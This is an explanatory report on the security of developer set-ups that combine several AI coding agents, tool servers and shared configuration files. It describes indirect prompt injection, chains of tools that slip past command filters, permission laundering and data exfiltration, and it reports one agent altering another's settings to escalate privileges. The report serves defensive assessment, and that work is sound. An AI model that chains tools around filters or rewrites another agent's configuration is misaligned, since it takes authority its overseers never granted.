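# Assessing the security of multi-tool AI developer stacks: how authority combines across coding agents, protocols and shared configuration

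## What is a multi-tool AI developer stack, and where does its authority come from?

A multi-tool AI developer stack is the set of AI coding agents, tool servers, editors, configuration files and credentials that one developer or team uses on the same code. A coding agent is a language model in a program that lets it read and write files, run commands and call outside services to do software work. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Cursor are the most widely used. Each vendor documents and secures its own product, but several of these products may work on the same files under the same user account on a developer's laptop. Together they can do things that no single vendor's documentation describes. Assessing a stack's security means working out what those things are, and above all which of them an outsider could trigger.

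### How a coding agent works

A coding agent runs in a loop. Its program sends the model the developer's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns either an answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to do something such as open a file, run the test suite or fetch a web page. The program carries out the call, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model for its next response. *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (Galster, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is asked for a new feature, finds the relevant parts of the code, changes them, runs the tests and revises its work based on the results. A single request can set off dozens of calls, and the developer may look at few of them.

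The model on its own can only produce text. The program around it determines whether a command runs, under whose account, and what input the model receives. By the middle of a task, that input includes the developer's request, the project's rules, a test log and perhaps a stranger's comment from a web page, all of which reach the model as one stream of text.

The harness is everything around the model that shapes what the agent does. Galster and colleagues sort its configurable parts into eight kinds. Context files are plain-text instructions that load into every session, and rules are further instructions at the system level. Skills bundle reusable knowledge and workflows, and commands are shortcuts for stored prompts. Subagents are specialized helpers that work alongside the main loop. Settings adjust the program, hooks are scripts that run at fixed points in the agent's work, and the eighth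 kind is files that register outside tools. The main distinction for security is between text, such as a context file, which the model may or may not follow, and code, such as a hook, which runs automatically.

Galster and colleagues found such configuration in 4,738 open-source repositories (a repository is a project's shared folder of code, together with its history). Of these, 4,463 had context files, but only 124 had tool registrations and 101 had hooks. The last two counts probably understate what developers run, because developers can also keep tool connections and hooks in personal settings outside the repository.

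### The protocols that join the parts

Most outside tools now reach coding agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which originated at Anthropic in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, the Linux Foundation project that oversees it. Before MCP, every AI application needed its own connector to every service. The foundation reports that MCP co-creator David Soria Parra argued in a keynote that people adopted the protocol less out of excitement than because repeatedly writing the same integrations was miserable.

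The Model Context Protocol (MCP) divides the work among hosts, clients and servers. The host is the program the developer uses, such as Claude Code or Cursor. A server is a separate program that offers tools, such as searching an issue tracker or querying a database. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a host can run many clients at once, and these handle its connections to servers. The MCP documentation also makes the host responsible for connection permissions, security policies, consent and the user's authorization decisions. No component in this architecture oversees the host. A developer with Cursor and Claude Code on one laptop therefore has two hosts, each with its own server list and consent decisions, and the architecture doesn't require either host to check the other's.

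A host can also act as a bridge, meaning a program that carries content or authority from one server or protocol to another. For example, an agent bridges two servers when it reads a bug report through one and then opens a code change through the other, even though the servers are not connected to each other.

MCP has spread very fast. SerpApi's *The State of MCP* puts monthly downloads of the MCP software development kits, the libraries for building clients and servers, at about 97 million in the first half of 2026, up from about 2 million at launch. Soria Parra's figure was more than 110 million. Downloads are a poor guide to how many people use MCP, because automated build systems fetch the same library repeatedly and some teams have MCP without having chosen it. According to Soria Parra, OpenAI's agent kit and LangChain, a popular framework for AI applications, both include it as a dependency.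 SerpApi also lists programs with built-in support, which is better evidence of MCP's reach. The list includes Claude, Cursor, Windsurf, Codex's command-line version, VS Code with Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini. A developer can attach the same server to nearly any of them, and the public registries offer somewhere between 9,400 and 17,000 servers.

The Agent-to-Agent Protocol (A2A), which Google developed, lets one agent delegate work to another, whereas MCP connects an agent to tools. The agent that takes on the work may belong to a different company and use tools that the first agent doesn't have. The Agent Client Protocol, which is unrelated to the Agent Communication Protocol despite having the same initials, connects a coding agent to an editor. According to JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), developers can use it to add dozens of agents, including Cursor, to JetBrains' code editors.

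Products can also be connected without any of this. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI published a quickly installed plugin that runs inside Claude Code, a competitor's product, and lets a session there start work in Codex. A developer can ask Codex to review code or take over a task, and can require Codex's approval before Claude Code finishes. The New Stack's *Cursor, Claude Code, and Codex are merging into one AI coding stack* (2026) explains that the plugin works through the copy of Codex already on the machine and uses the developer's existing login and configuration.

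### How common are mixed stacks?

Coding agents are now common in professional software development. In the JetBrains survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, conducted from May to July 2026, 90 percent used them at work at least weekly and 68 percent daily. Other surveys found lower rates. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), 59 percent of respondents used agents at work at any frequency, up from 31 percent a year earlier, and 40 percent of developers used them daily. Differences in sampling and in the definition of an agent probably explain much of the gap.

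The surveys mostly ask about one product at a time, so it is harder to establish how many developers combine several agents on the same code. JetBrains' numbers give a rough minimum. About 39 percent of developers used Claude Code at work and 31 percent named it as their most used AI coding tool, so some 8 percent of all developers use Claude Code but use something else more. That figure excludes people who mix other products.

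*AI Tooling for Software Engineers in 2026* (Gergely, 2026) gives a higher estimate. Most of the 906 Pragmatic Engineer newsletter subscribers it surveyed used between two and four AI tools. But that count seems to include chatbots, only 55 percent said they regularly used agents, and people who subscribe to an engineering newsletter may well be keener on new tools than their colleagues. The survey is more useful for its description of a common arrangement, in which Claude Code does the work in a terminal window and the developer checks it in an editor beside it. One engineer at Stripe told IT Brew's *The most popular AI coding tools right now* that there was little reason to switch from a familiar agent to one that wasn't substantially better.

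People who do combine agents tend to use them daily. Stack Overflow reports 85 percent daily use for set-ups with multiple specialized agents, against 54 percent for single agents.

Repositories provide a second kind of evidence, because different agents look for instruction files with different names. Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, examined 1,000 repositories that had already received code from AI agents. Among those with instruction files, 42.2 percent of the more popular projects and 21.6 percent of the less popular ones kept files in two or more formats. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checked 22,854 active repositories selected by popularity instead of agent use. He found that 6,006 had an AGENTS.md file (a format meant for any agent) or a CLAUDE.md file (for Claude Code),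 and 2,388 had both.

The two files show that many projects prepare for a mixture of agents, often with a single set of instructions. Zarzycki found that in 1,540 of the 2,388 repositories, CLAUDE.md just refers the agent to AGENTS.md, so a change to AGENTS.md can reach agents from several vendors. Having both files doesn't prove that any one person runs two agents, since a project may simply expect its contributors to prefer different agents.

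### Permission and authority

Security people distinguish a component's permissions, which it is granted directly, from its authority, which is everything it can cause to happen. That authority includes what other components do when they act on its output.

An office assistant, for example, might have no right to sign payments but prepare the folder of payment orders that the manager signs every Friday without reading them. The bank's records list only the manager as a signatory. The assistant has permission only to put paper in the folder, but has the authority to move the company's money. That authority would shrink as soon as the manager began reading the orders.

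An agent's authority in a developer stack comes first from the operating system. When a developer starts an agent in a terminal, it normally runs under the developer's account and, unless something restricts it, can open any file the developer can, including other projects, private notes and key files. The account was designed for a person, who would have no reason to open most of those files while fixing a bug.

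Stored tokens extend this reach beyond the machine. A token is a string of characters that a service accepts in place of a password. Developers keep tokens for code hosts, package registries and AI services in files and environment variables. An ordinary token works for whoever presents it, and the service generally cannot tell whether that was the developer, an agent or a script. OpenAI's plugin for Claude Code relies on this when it reuses the developer's Codex login.

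Cloud identities can grant access on a larger scale. A laptop may have an active session with a company's cloud account, and an agent on a remote machine may run under a role that an administrator assigned to that machine. The role might allow anything from reading logs to deleting a database. The permissions belong to the identity, so any program that can use it gets all of them.

Tool servers are easier to overlook. A host can reach an MCP server over the network or start one as a local process on the developer's machine. According to the Model Context Protocol overview, the protocol's authorization framework is for HTTP-based transports, meaning network-style connections. A local server that exchanges messages directly with its host usually gets its authority from the account that started it. If such a server offers a single tool for searching notes, the agent can ask it only to search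 notes, but the server still runs as the developer and can do what the developer's other programs can do.

Approval settings and sandbox rules limit authority. With approvals on, the host pauses before certain calls and asks the developer. Many hosts also let the developer permanently approve a whole class of calls, which amounts to a new permission, often granted in a hurry. In a sandbox, the operating system confines the agent's process to certain folders or cuts it off from the network. One founding engineer told IT Brew about going further and running Codex on isolated servers. These limits apply only to the process they surround, so they don't restrict a different program that later opens a file the process wrote.

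A written instruction to an agent does not enforce a limit of this kind. The Stripe engineer, for example, keeps a line in CLAUDE.md instructing the agent to make no changes without asking. The model reads this line as text and will probably comply most of the time, but if it produces a write call anyway, only an approval setting or a sandbox will stop the call.

### Untrusted text and the whole stack

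Much of what an agent reads comes from people the developer has never met. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in this content, for example in a web page or an issue, and the agent follows them. The attacker doesn't need an account on the developer's machine and only has to be able to write somewhere the agent will read. Vendors train their models to resist these attacks, and some attempts fail. But the model receives the planted text in the same stream as the developer's request, and no known training makes it tell the two apart every time.

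In software analysis, a source is a place where untrusted content enters, and a sink is an operation that can do harm, such as using a credential or sending data out. A per-tool review assesses one product or server and treats everything around it as fixed. It can look for routes from source to sink inside that product, but connecting products may create more routes. The compound authorization surface is the set of all routes from source to sink when every component of a stack is connected.

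An April 2026 blog post raises the question of how to assess that surface. It notes that each vendor's security model covers that vendor's own tool, and proposes that a stack-level assessment would have to model which tools can reach which contexts through which protocols, and which trust assumptions span several vendors. The post is commentary without measurements, so it doesn't show how often combinations fail.

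Two agents are enough to raise the problem. Say a developer uses a terminal agent and an editor agent on one repository, much like the arrangement in Gergely's survey. The editor agent reads web pages, mostly documentation, and may write to the repository. The terminal agent loads two files from the repository whenever it starts, and it has a cloud credential so that it can deploy the finished software. The agents exchange no messages, and no protocol connects them. The editor agent has no cloud credential and no permission to change the cloud account. Whether it has the authority to change something there depends on whether it may write to the two files that the terminal agent loads, and on what the terminal agent does after reading them.

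## Why can every tool pass its own review while the combination fails?

Suppose a different security reviewer checks each agent in that pair. The editor agent's reviewer confirms that it writes only inside the repository. The terminal agent's reviewer confirms that it takes standing instructions only from the developer's own project and uses its credential only to deploy. Both reports can be accurate. But the terminal agent's reviewer assumed that the developer, or someone the developer trusts, wrote those instructions, and neither reviewer could have noticed that the editor agent might write them too.

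### What a per-tool review takes for granted

MCP leaves most security enforcement to the individual server, which encourages people to review tools one at a time. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists input validation, authentication and the boundaries between tools among each server's responsibilities. The usual checks are sensible, but each depends on something outside the tool.

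Reviewers who check input validation follow data from a tool's parameters to the operations it performs. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) automates this by scanning handlers, the code that runs when an agent calls a tool, for attacker-controlled input that reaches a sensitive operation unsanitized. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) recommends that server developers add validation, audit logs and schema constraints, which restrict the form of each parameter. These measures mostly concern what arrives in the call. If the handler also opens a file, a schema can require a well-formed path, but it can't restrict who wrote the file.

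A command filter compares the text of a command with a list of forbidden or permitted strings, on the assumption that the text shows what the command will do. That works for a command that deletes a named file, but not for one that runs a script, because the effects depend on what the script does.

Authentication identifies the program or account that sent a request. The server then treats the request as something the account's owner wants, which is usually right when a person is typing but not when a coding agent is acting on text planted by an attacker.

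Some reviewers also compare a tool's behavior with its description. This catches a "weather" tool that secretly reads key files, but not a tool that writes files as described, whatever another program later does with them.

Finally, a review covers only the version reviewed. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) deals with servers that change after people have come to trust them. It also cites an earlier scan by Hasan and colleagues, who found general vulnerabilities in 7.2 percent of 1,899 open-source servers. The other servers may be safe individually, but the scan is not evidence that they are safe to combine.

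Reviewers can hardly avoid assumptions like these, because they don't know what else a customer will install. A registry of 10,000 servers allows about 50 million pairs, and a developer may well run more than two servers.

### Two tools that defeat a filter

Zha and colleagues give the example of a server with two terminal tools. One runs commands but rejects any that contains a forbidden string, such as the command for deleting files. The other saves text to a file. An attacker who can use both can save the forbidden operation in a script with the second tool, then run the script with the first. The filter allows this because the command contains only the script's name.

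Both tools did what their developer intended. An experienced reviewer might still object to the filter, since a list of forbidden strings is a weak defense in any setting. But the severity of this weakness depends on whether an untrusted party can put a file on the machine, which the reviewer can't determine from the command tool's code.

In their browser example, a server lets an agent open pages, click on them and upload files, all ordinary browser actions. No filter is weak, but together the tools could send a private file from the developer's machine to an attacker's website. The vendor initially considered the report out of scope, but about two weeks later it fixed the problem by changing how the upload tool handles file paths. Finding the problem had required looking at all three tools.

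A combination can also fail even when every step has permission, a problem that *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls permission laundering. In the paper's example, an agent reads a confidential document, summarizes it and sends the summary to an outside address. The agent may have permission for each step, but the rule against sending out confidential material applies to the whole sequence, so a check on any single call can miss the violation.

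### How SCAN-MCP finds chains

Program analysis normally follows a call graph, a map of which functions call which others. The file-writing tool never calls the command tool, so the call graph has no link between them. They are connected only when a model or a user invokes one after the other. Zha and colleagues built SCAN-MCP to work out these missing links.

They collected public servers from GitHub and four MCP marketplaces between April and July 2025. After removing dead links, duplicates and entries without tools, they had 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools. For each tool, SCAN-MCP finds the handler and extracts its code, along with the local functions it calls. A language model proposes the match between tool and handler, and the program checks it against the source code. This failed for about 11 percent of the tools, which the analysis left out.

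The model next summarizes what each tool does, where it takes in data and which sensitive operations it performs. SCAN-MCP then goes through every ordered pair of tools in a server and asks the model two questions. Could the first tool's output or side effect feed the second, perhaps through a file or a database record? Could the first tool create a condition that the second needs? A yes to the first question is a dataflow link and a yes to the second is an enablement link. The result is a graph with tools as its points, in which SCAN-MCP searches for chains that pass six tests, or gates:

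1. Each link between two tools has at least one of the two labels.
2. The chain starts at a tool that takes in untrusted input.
3. It ends at a tool that can affect the server or expose something to the network.
4. A path leads from start to end without visiting any tool twice.
5. At least one link on the path is a dataflow link.
6. The path has at most three links, and so at most four tools.

The gates are ordinary code, so the model can't override them, although they do rely on labels that the model supplied. For each surviving candidate, the model drafts a test with an observable effect, such as a new file or an outgoing connection. SCAN-MCP then counts the candidate as a reported finding, before anyone has run the test.

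### What the scan found

SCAN-MCP produced 27,123 reports across the whole collection, and 8,422 of them (31 percent) described tool chains. Chains made up nearly half of the reports about broken access control, such as overly broad file access, but only about a quarter of those about injection, such as unwanted command execution. Some reports describe nearly the same path, and when Zha and colleagues grouped similar reports, 6,848 groups of chains remained.

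To find out how many reports were real, the researchers drew a stratified random sample of 100 servers with 150 reports. Analysts set up each server in an isolated virtual machine, made the calls and checked whether the predicted effect occurred. They confirmed 124 reports, or 83 percent, including 19 of the 20 reported chains. The other 105 confirmed reports involved one tool. Some of the unconfirmed reports may still be real, because testing them required accounts or storage services that the analysts didn't have.

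In the most informative test, a control experiment, the analysts returned the server to the same clean state for each of the 19 confirmed chains and used only the last tool, with the same attacker privileges. They tried valid, repeated and encoded inputs but never reproduced the effect. This answers the most obvious objection, that SCAN-MCP had found 19 defective tools and added harmless steps before them. A cleverer input might still have worked in some cases, but the analysts had made a reasonable effort to find one.

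Zha and colleagues also ran four other analyzers on the same 100 servers. Semgrep applied fixed rules to source code, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard used a language model, and Cisco's mcp-scanner compared each tool's code with its description. The fourth was the model used in SCAN-MCP, run directly on the code without the rest of the system.

| Analyzer | Chains confirmed / reported | Single-tool flaws confirmed / reported |
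|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 0 / 0 | 27 / 141 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 0 / 0 | 70 / 191 |
| mcp-scanner | 0 / 0 | 0 / 2 |
| Language model alone | 6 / 8 | 58 / 118 |
| SCAN-MCP | 19 / 20 | 105 / 130 |

The three existing scanners found no chains because, as configured for the test, they looked at one tool at a time. Software other than SCAN-MCP can find chains, since the unaided model found six. The comparison also excluded two scanners, snyk-agent-scan and mcp-shield, because they examine deployed configurations instead of source code. SCAN-MCP does not replace single-tool scanners, as it missed 43 real single-tool flaws that AI-Infra-Guard found.

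### How far the evidence reaches

The 31 percent figure is easy to misread because chains made up only 19 of the 124 confirmed findings, about 15 percent, and came from nine of the 100 servers. Servers with 50 or more tools explain part of the gap. They produced 31 percent of all chain reports in the full collection but none in the sample. Of the 20 chain reports in the sample, 19 were confirmed, but that rate is untested on these larger servers, where the most chains are possible. It is also untested outside Python and TypeScript, the languages of all 20 reports.

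SCAN-MCP misses some chains too. When Zha and colleagues switched off the filters that require evidence from the code, the system reported 96 chains in the same sample and the analysts confirmed 27, eight more than before. Nobody knows how many more there are. Nine out of 100 servers is therefore better read as the minimum number with the problem in that sample than as an estimate.

The analysts also called the tools directly, and the study's threat model assumes an attacker who can already invoke a server's tools through ordinary prompts or programs. The 19 chains show what happens once someone makes the calls in the right order. They don't measure how often planted text would lead a coding agent to make those calls, which depends on the model, the approval settings and what else the agent has read.

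For a mixed developer stack, the study's biggest limitation is that every chain lay inside one server. Zha and colleagues leave chains across servers to future work. The cost of labeling more pairs doesn't seem prohibitive. Five servers with 22 tools each have 11,990 ordered pairs of tools, and the model could label them all for about five dollars at the study's measured price. The harder problem is knowing what the servers share. When two tools are in one code base, a reviewer may be able to see in the code that one writes to a folder the other reads. Whether tools from different vendors share a folder can depend on how each developer has set up their laptop.

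Chains across vendors are likely. *Where Does MCP Security End?* (2026) notes that deployments often run several MCP servers, and *Breaking the Protocol* (2026) finds that the MCP specification defines no isolation boundary between them. Programs under one user account can also exchange files, even if their makers didn't plan for it. A developer who writes both tools in a server has a chance to spot the problem, but two vendors may never see each other's code.

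The rate across vendors could also be lower, because tools in one server often share files and state by design, whereas separate servers may run in different containers or on different machines. The scan shows that cross-vendor chains are plausible, but it did not measure them.

In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined eight widely used coding agents and identified 15 security issues. They withheld the agents' names while vendors dealt with the reports. By combining issues, they ran arbitrary commands in five agents and stole data from anywhere on the system in four, in each case without user approval. All eight agents had at least one route by which outside content could reach the model.

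Most of these chains also lie within a single product, whose vendor controlled the file tools, the command tools and the approval system and could have tested them together. Vendors classified some of the reported behavior as intended, partly because an attack begins with the user asking the agent to read something. The counts describe 2025 versions of coding agents, which have changed a great deal since then.

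One of the study's observations crosses a vendor boundary. In one agent, third-party editor extensions could supply tools and decide for themselves whether those tools needed the user's approval. Lee and colleagues found that seven of the ten most-installed extensions with such tools didn't ask for approval, while the agent's own web-fetching tool always did. A reviewer who tested only the built-in tools would have found a consistent approval policy and missed that extensions didn't have to follow it.

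### The older theoretical reason

Part of the explanation is simple: some harmful results need two ingredients, and a review of one component finds only one of them. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, puts this in terms of sets. Start with a set of capabilities *A*, and keep adding whatever those capabilities jointly make possible until nothing new appears. The result is the closure of *A*, written cl(*A*), and *A* is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. Let *w* be the ability to write any file, *r* the ability to run a file, and *f* the forbidden ability to run any code at all, which requires both *w* and *r*. Then

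cl({*w*}) = {*w*}, cl({*r*}) = {*r*}, but cl({*w*, *r*}) = {*w*, *r*, *f*}.

In Spera's example, each set is safe on its own but their union is not. Spera concedes that the example is deliberately simple and that security researchers have studied the phenomenon for decades. Spera works for a company and has filed for a patent on the method. Spera also found steps that needed several earlier results at once in 42.6 percent of 900 multi-tool task records from public benchmarks. Such dependencies are evidently common, but most are harmless, such as needing both a date and a destination to book a flight.

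Requiring each component to stay safe whatever surrounds it may not make the combination safe. Security theorists tried this approach in the 1980s and found that even a demanding property could fail when they connected two systems that each had it. *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) is the classic reference.

The setting was military computing, where some users are cleared to see secrets and others are not. A system satisfies noninterference if nothing the cleared users do changes what the other users see. A deterministic system, whose inputs fully determine its outputs, meets this condition if deleting all the cleared users' inputs leaves the other users' outputs unchanged.

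Many real systems can respond to the same inputs in several ways, so McCullough extended the idea to generalized noninterference. *A General Theory of Security Properties* (Zakinthinos and Lee, 1997) defines it roughly as a requirement on every possible history of the system. If secret inputs are added or removed, adding or removing only secret outputs must be enough to produce another valid history. The public events stay the same, so a public observer can't tell which secret inputs occurred.

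*Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, including McCullough, 1996) gives a small counterexample. System A receives secret messages and can send them at any time. At some point it sends a public stop signal, then publicly announces whether the total number of secret messages it had sent and received before the signal was odd or even. System B works the same way, except that it receives the stop signal instead of sending it.

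Each system is secure on its own. An observer who sees "odd" learns nothing about the secret inputs, because an extra secret output could always have balanced an extra input. Brackin and colleagues state the example for a closely related property, deducibility security, but the same argument shows that A and B also satisfy generalized noninterference.

Now connect them, so that each system's secret outputs become the other's secret inputs and A's stop signal goes to B. Suppose they exchange *n* secret messages before the signal, while *a* secret messages reach A from outside and *b* reach B. A announces whether *n* + *a* is odd or even, and B does the same for *n* + *b*. The two totals add up to

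(*n* + *a*) + (*n* + *b*) = 2*n* + *a* + *b*.

Since 2*n* is always even, the announcements differ exactly when *a* + *b* is odd. If the systems exchange three messages and A receives one more from outside, A counts four and announces "even", while B counts three and announces "odd". The observer then knows that a secret message came in from outside, which they could not learn from either announcement alone.

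Each system was protected because it could send an extra secret message that no one else counted. Once the systems are connected, the other system counts that message too, so it changes both totals and no longer hides anything. The original analysis of A was correct, but it held only while nothing downstream counted A's secret output.

### Which properties survive connection?

Brackin and colleagues trace the failure to how B handles a secret input that arrives just before the stop signal. The input changes B's response to the signal, which is public. This violates McCullough's replacement property, restrictiveness. Under restrictiveness, two states that look alike to the public must respond alike to the same public inputs and still look alike afterward, whatever secret inputs came in between. McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, describes restrictiveness as a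 "hookup" property, meaning that combining systems that have it produces a larger system that also has it.

Later researchers found other properties that survive any connection. *On the Composition of Secure Systems* (Mantel, 2002) includes forward correctability and separability among them, and adds a weaker version of forward correctability. Separability is the easiest to picture, since it makes the secret and public sides behave like two unconnected systems. But Zakinthinos and Lee point out that it also rules out a harmless system that copies public events into a secret archive. They propose a less strict alternative, the perfect security property, and prove that it survives connection too.

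The other option is to restrict how systems are connected. McLean's *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* shows that generalized noninterference still holds when one system only passes its output to the next, but can fail when there is feedback, meaning that information also travels back. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference composes without feedback, and gave a way to connect systems that preserves it even with feedback.

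In a developer stack, the main concern is often whether untrusted content can influence a privileged action, rather than whether secrets can leak. The same kind of definition can express this concern if untrusted content takes the place of the secret inputs, and McLean mentions integrity requirements of this sort. Under such a definition, the file-writing chain fails for a different reason than McCullough's counterexample. In the chain, information flows only from the writing tool to the command tool, so the combination would have satisfied generalized noninterference if both tools had. The command tool didn't, because the contents of an untrusted file can change what it does. Its review had checked only the text of commands, which is a far weaker test.

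Stricter reviews could therefore prevent many one-way chains. They would be less reliable when two coding agents read and write the same repository, because each agent's output can return to it through the other's work. Restrictiveness would cover that case, but proving that a system has this property requires describing every state the system can be in and how it moves between them, and nobody has such a description for a language model. An agent that fully satisfied such a property for untrusted content would also be of limited use, since a stranger's bug report could never lead it to change any code.

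## How do shared configuration files spread authority, and why is their effect hard to read?

The earlier example of an editor agent and a terminal agent depended on two files in the repository that the terminal agent loads when it starts. Suppose one is AGENTS.md, which contains instructions, and the other is a settings file that lists commands the terminal agent may run without asking. The editor agent's permission to edit the project covers both files as ordinary project files, but the terminal agent treats them as policy. AGENTS.md influences what the model attempts, and the settings file determines which attempts go ahead without the developer's approval.

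The editor agent therefore gets part of its authority from the terminal agent's loading rules, which another vendor wrote and can change. Anyone assessing the stack has to know the loading rules of every product in it.

### Five jobs for configuration files

Configuration files in a developer stack instruct the model, declare tool servers, grant approvals, run hooks and package skills. One file can do several of these jobs.

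AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md mainly contain instructions for coding agents. Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md as context for the model, not enforced configuration, and warns that Claude may choose arbitrarily between conflicting instructions.

Even the text of the instructions can be hard to determine. A CLAUDE.md file can import other files by naming their paths, and those files can import others, up to four steps from the original. Claude Code also strips certain comments before it loads the file. A reviewer who opens only CLAUDE.md may therefore see different text from what the model receives.

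A tool-server declaration names an MCP server and specifies how to reach or start it. For a local server, this amounts to an instruction to run a program under the developer's account.

Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence* gives the example of an approval rule that lets Claude Code run a project's tests without asking. The rule specifies the command, but files in the repository determine what the tests do.

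Anthropic recommends hooks for reliably blocking an action because they run regardless of what the model decides. For the same reason, a hook that someone else wrote is a program that runs on the developer's machine without the model choosing to run it.

Besides bundling knowledge and workflows, a skill can approve tools in advance through a field called "allowed-tools". In Claude Code, the field only adds approvals, as *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) explains, although its name suggests a limit. The skill can still use unlisted tools, subject to the usual permission prompts. The extra approvals last until the user's next message. Other products may treat the field differently.

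### What each product loads

Claude Code and Codex use similar kinds of configuration files but apply different rules to them. The table is based on Anthropic's documentation from late 2026 and OpenAI's from May and June 2026.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction files | CLAUDE.md, CLAUDE.local.md and files in .claude/rules/; AGENTS.md if the project has no CLAUDE.md | In each folder, the first it finds of AGENTS.override.md, AGENTS.md and any other names the user has listed |
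| When they load | At the start, for the working folder and those above it; in subfolders, when Claude works with a file there | Once per run, from the project's top folder down to the working folder |
| Order of instructions | Broadest first; all stay in the text, and the model may follow either of two that conflict | Broadest first; all stay in the text, and later ones are meant to prevail |
| Order of settings, strongest first | Organization, command line, personal settings for this project, shared project settings, personal settings for all projects | Command line, profile, project (nearest folder first), user, system, built-in defaults, all within the organization's limits |
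| Before the user trusts the project | Some shared settings wait, including approval rules | Codex skips the .codex/ folder, including its settings and hooks |
| Settings a repository can't change | The "auto" and "bypassPermissions" approval modes; most telemetry exports | Login providers, where credentials go, notification and telemetry commands |
| What administrators can lock | Approval rules, sandbox, tool servers, login, available models | Approval policy, sandbox modes, web search, command rules, hooks, tool servers |

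Cursor and GitHub Copilot add their own files. According to Brooks, Cursor reads AGENTS.md as a simple alternative to its own rules, but AGENTS.md lacks the fields that determine when a Cursor rule applies, so a team can't limit it to certain files as it can a Cursor rule. Copilot accepts custom agent definitions, and Kapner and colleagues note that each must include a description.

The products also keep separate lists of tool servers. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) gives the locations in the user's home folder: .claude.json for Claude Code, .codex/config.toml for Codex and .cursor/mcp.json for Cursor. VS Code and Copilot use files named mcp.json. Many products also read server declarations from the repository. A developer who uses all four may have the same server in four lists, perhaps in four versions, and removing it from one leaves it in the others.

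### Files that cross from one product to another

The most important cell in the table is probably the one about AGENTS.md, because it changed during 2026. In June, Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* stated that Claude Code read CLAUDE.md and not AGENTS.md. From version 2.1.277, Claude Code reads AGENTS.md by default when it finds no project CLAUDE.md in the working folder or any folder above it. A software update could therefore have turned a team's unchanged AGENTS.md into instructions for another agent, although Claude Code prints a line in interactive sessions when this happens.

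Adding a configuration file can also stop an agent from reading another one. CLAUDE.local.md is for private notes about a project, such as a developer's preferred test data. But it counts as a CLAUDE.md for this rule, so creating one in a project that relies on AGENTS.md stops Claude Code from reading the team's file, including any warnings in it. Anthropic offers a setting that loads both.

OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* explains that users can list other file names for Codex to look for when a folder has no AGENTS.md. A document that a team wrote for people, such as a guide for new staff, can become instructions for an agent if its file name is on that list. The list is in a user's settings, so neither the document nor its history would show the change.

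Developers can also move whole set-ups between products. OpenAI's *Migrate to Codex* describes a function that imports instructions, settings, skills, tool servers, hooks and recent sessions from another agent. The user sees what Codex has found and chooses what to import. Vaughan's *The /import Expansion in v0.145* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the function in Codex's command-line version expanded to cover Cursor as well as Claude Code, and to include project memories.

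Memories deserve attention because an agent writes them. Claude Code's automatic memory, which is on by default, saves notes on topics like build commands and debugging, then loads the beginning of those notes in later sessions. After an import, notes that Claude Code wrote may become context for Codex. The main safeguard is the developer's review during the import, when most people just want their new tool to work like the old one.

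### How settings combine

Most Claude Code settings follow the order in the table, so the strongest file that sets a value determines it. Lists are different. If a developer's personal list of approved commands is *U*, the team's list is *P* and the local list for the project is *L*, the combined list is

*U* ∪ *P* ∪ *L*,

that is, everything that appears in any of them. Say the personal file approves a code formatter, the team's file approves the test suite and the local file approves a deployment command. Claude Code may then run all three without asking, although no file lists all three. The /status command shows which files are active but not which one supplied each value.

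Codex resolves its project files differently. When several files define the same key, Codex uses the value from the one nearest the working folder, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*. Someone who knows only one of the two products could easily misjudge how the other resolves its files.

Administrators can also set a policy for Claude Code, delivered through Anthropic's servers, through device-management software or as a file on each machine. According to Anthropic, Claude Code by default uses the highest-ranked of these sources that contains any policy setting and ignores most of what is in the others. If a security team installed a file with dozens of restrictions and another team later set a single preference in the online console, most of the file's restrictions would stop applying. Claude Code gives no warning when this happens, though its /status command names the source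 it skipped. Administrators can choose to combine the sources instead.

Codex handles that case more safely, because lower-ranked sources fill in whatever the higher ones leave unset. However, OpenAI's *Managed configuration* says that Codex applies cloud policies on a best-effort basis, and runs without a policy if it has no valid saved copy and can't download one. An administrator who needs a restriction to hold during a network failure can also put it in the policy file on the machine.

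An organization's policy may not apply at all in some sessions. For instance, a Claude Code session in Anthropic's cloud doesn't read the policy file on the developer's laptop. A locked setting also applies only to the product it belongs to, so an administrator who bans a tool server in Claude Code has to ban it separately in Codex and Cursor.

### Location as a stand-in for authorship

Because a repository may contain files from strangers, Codex and Claude Code restrict shared configuration in projects the user hasn't marked as trusted. Codex ignores everything in the .codex/ folder, and Claude Code holds back the approval rules in the shared settings file. These checks help a developer who has just downloaded somebody else's code more than one working in a project trusted months ago, where several agents now write files every day. OpenAI also describes the Codex check as applying to .codex/,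 so it may not cover AGENTS.md, which is outside that folder.

Files in personal locations get fewer checks. Claude Code asks the user before a project's CLAUDE.md first imports a file from outside the working folder. It normally doesn't ask about imports in the CLAUDE.md in the user's home folder, on the grounds that the user wrote that file. It also applies the approval rules in a project's local settings file without the trust step if git, the version-control program, doesn't track the file. Anthropic reasons that such a file belongs to the user, not the repository.

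That reasoning holds when only the developer and one well-behaved agent write to those locations. When several agents run under the same account, a file's location no longer shows who wrote it. Willison's *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* (2025) reports that security researchers have shown one agent altering another's settings.

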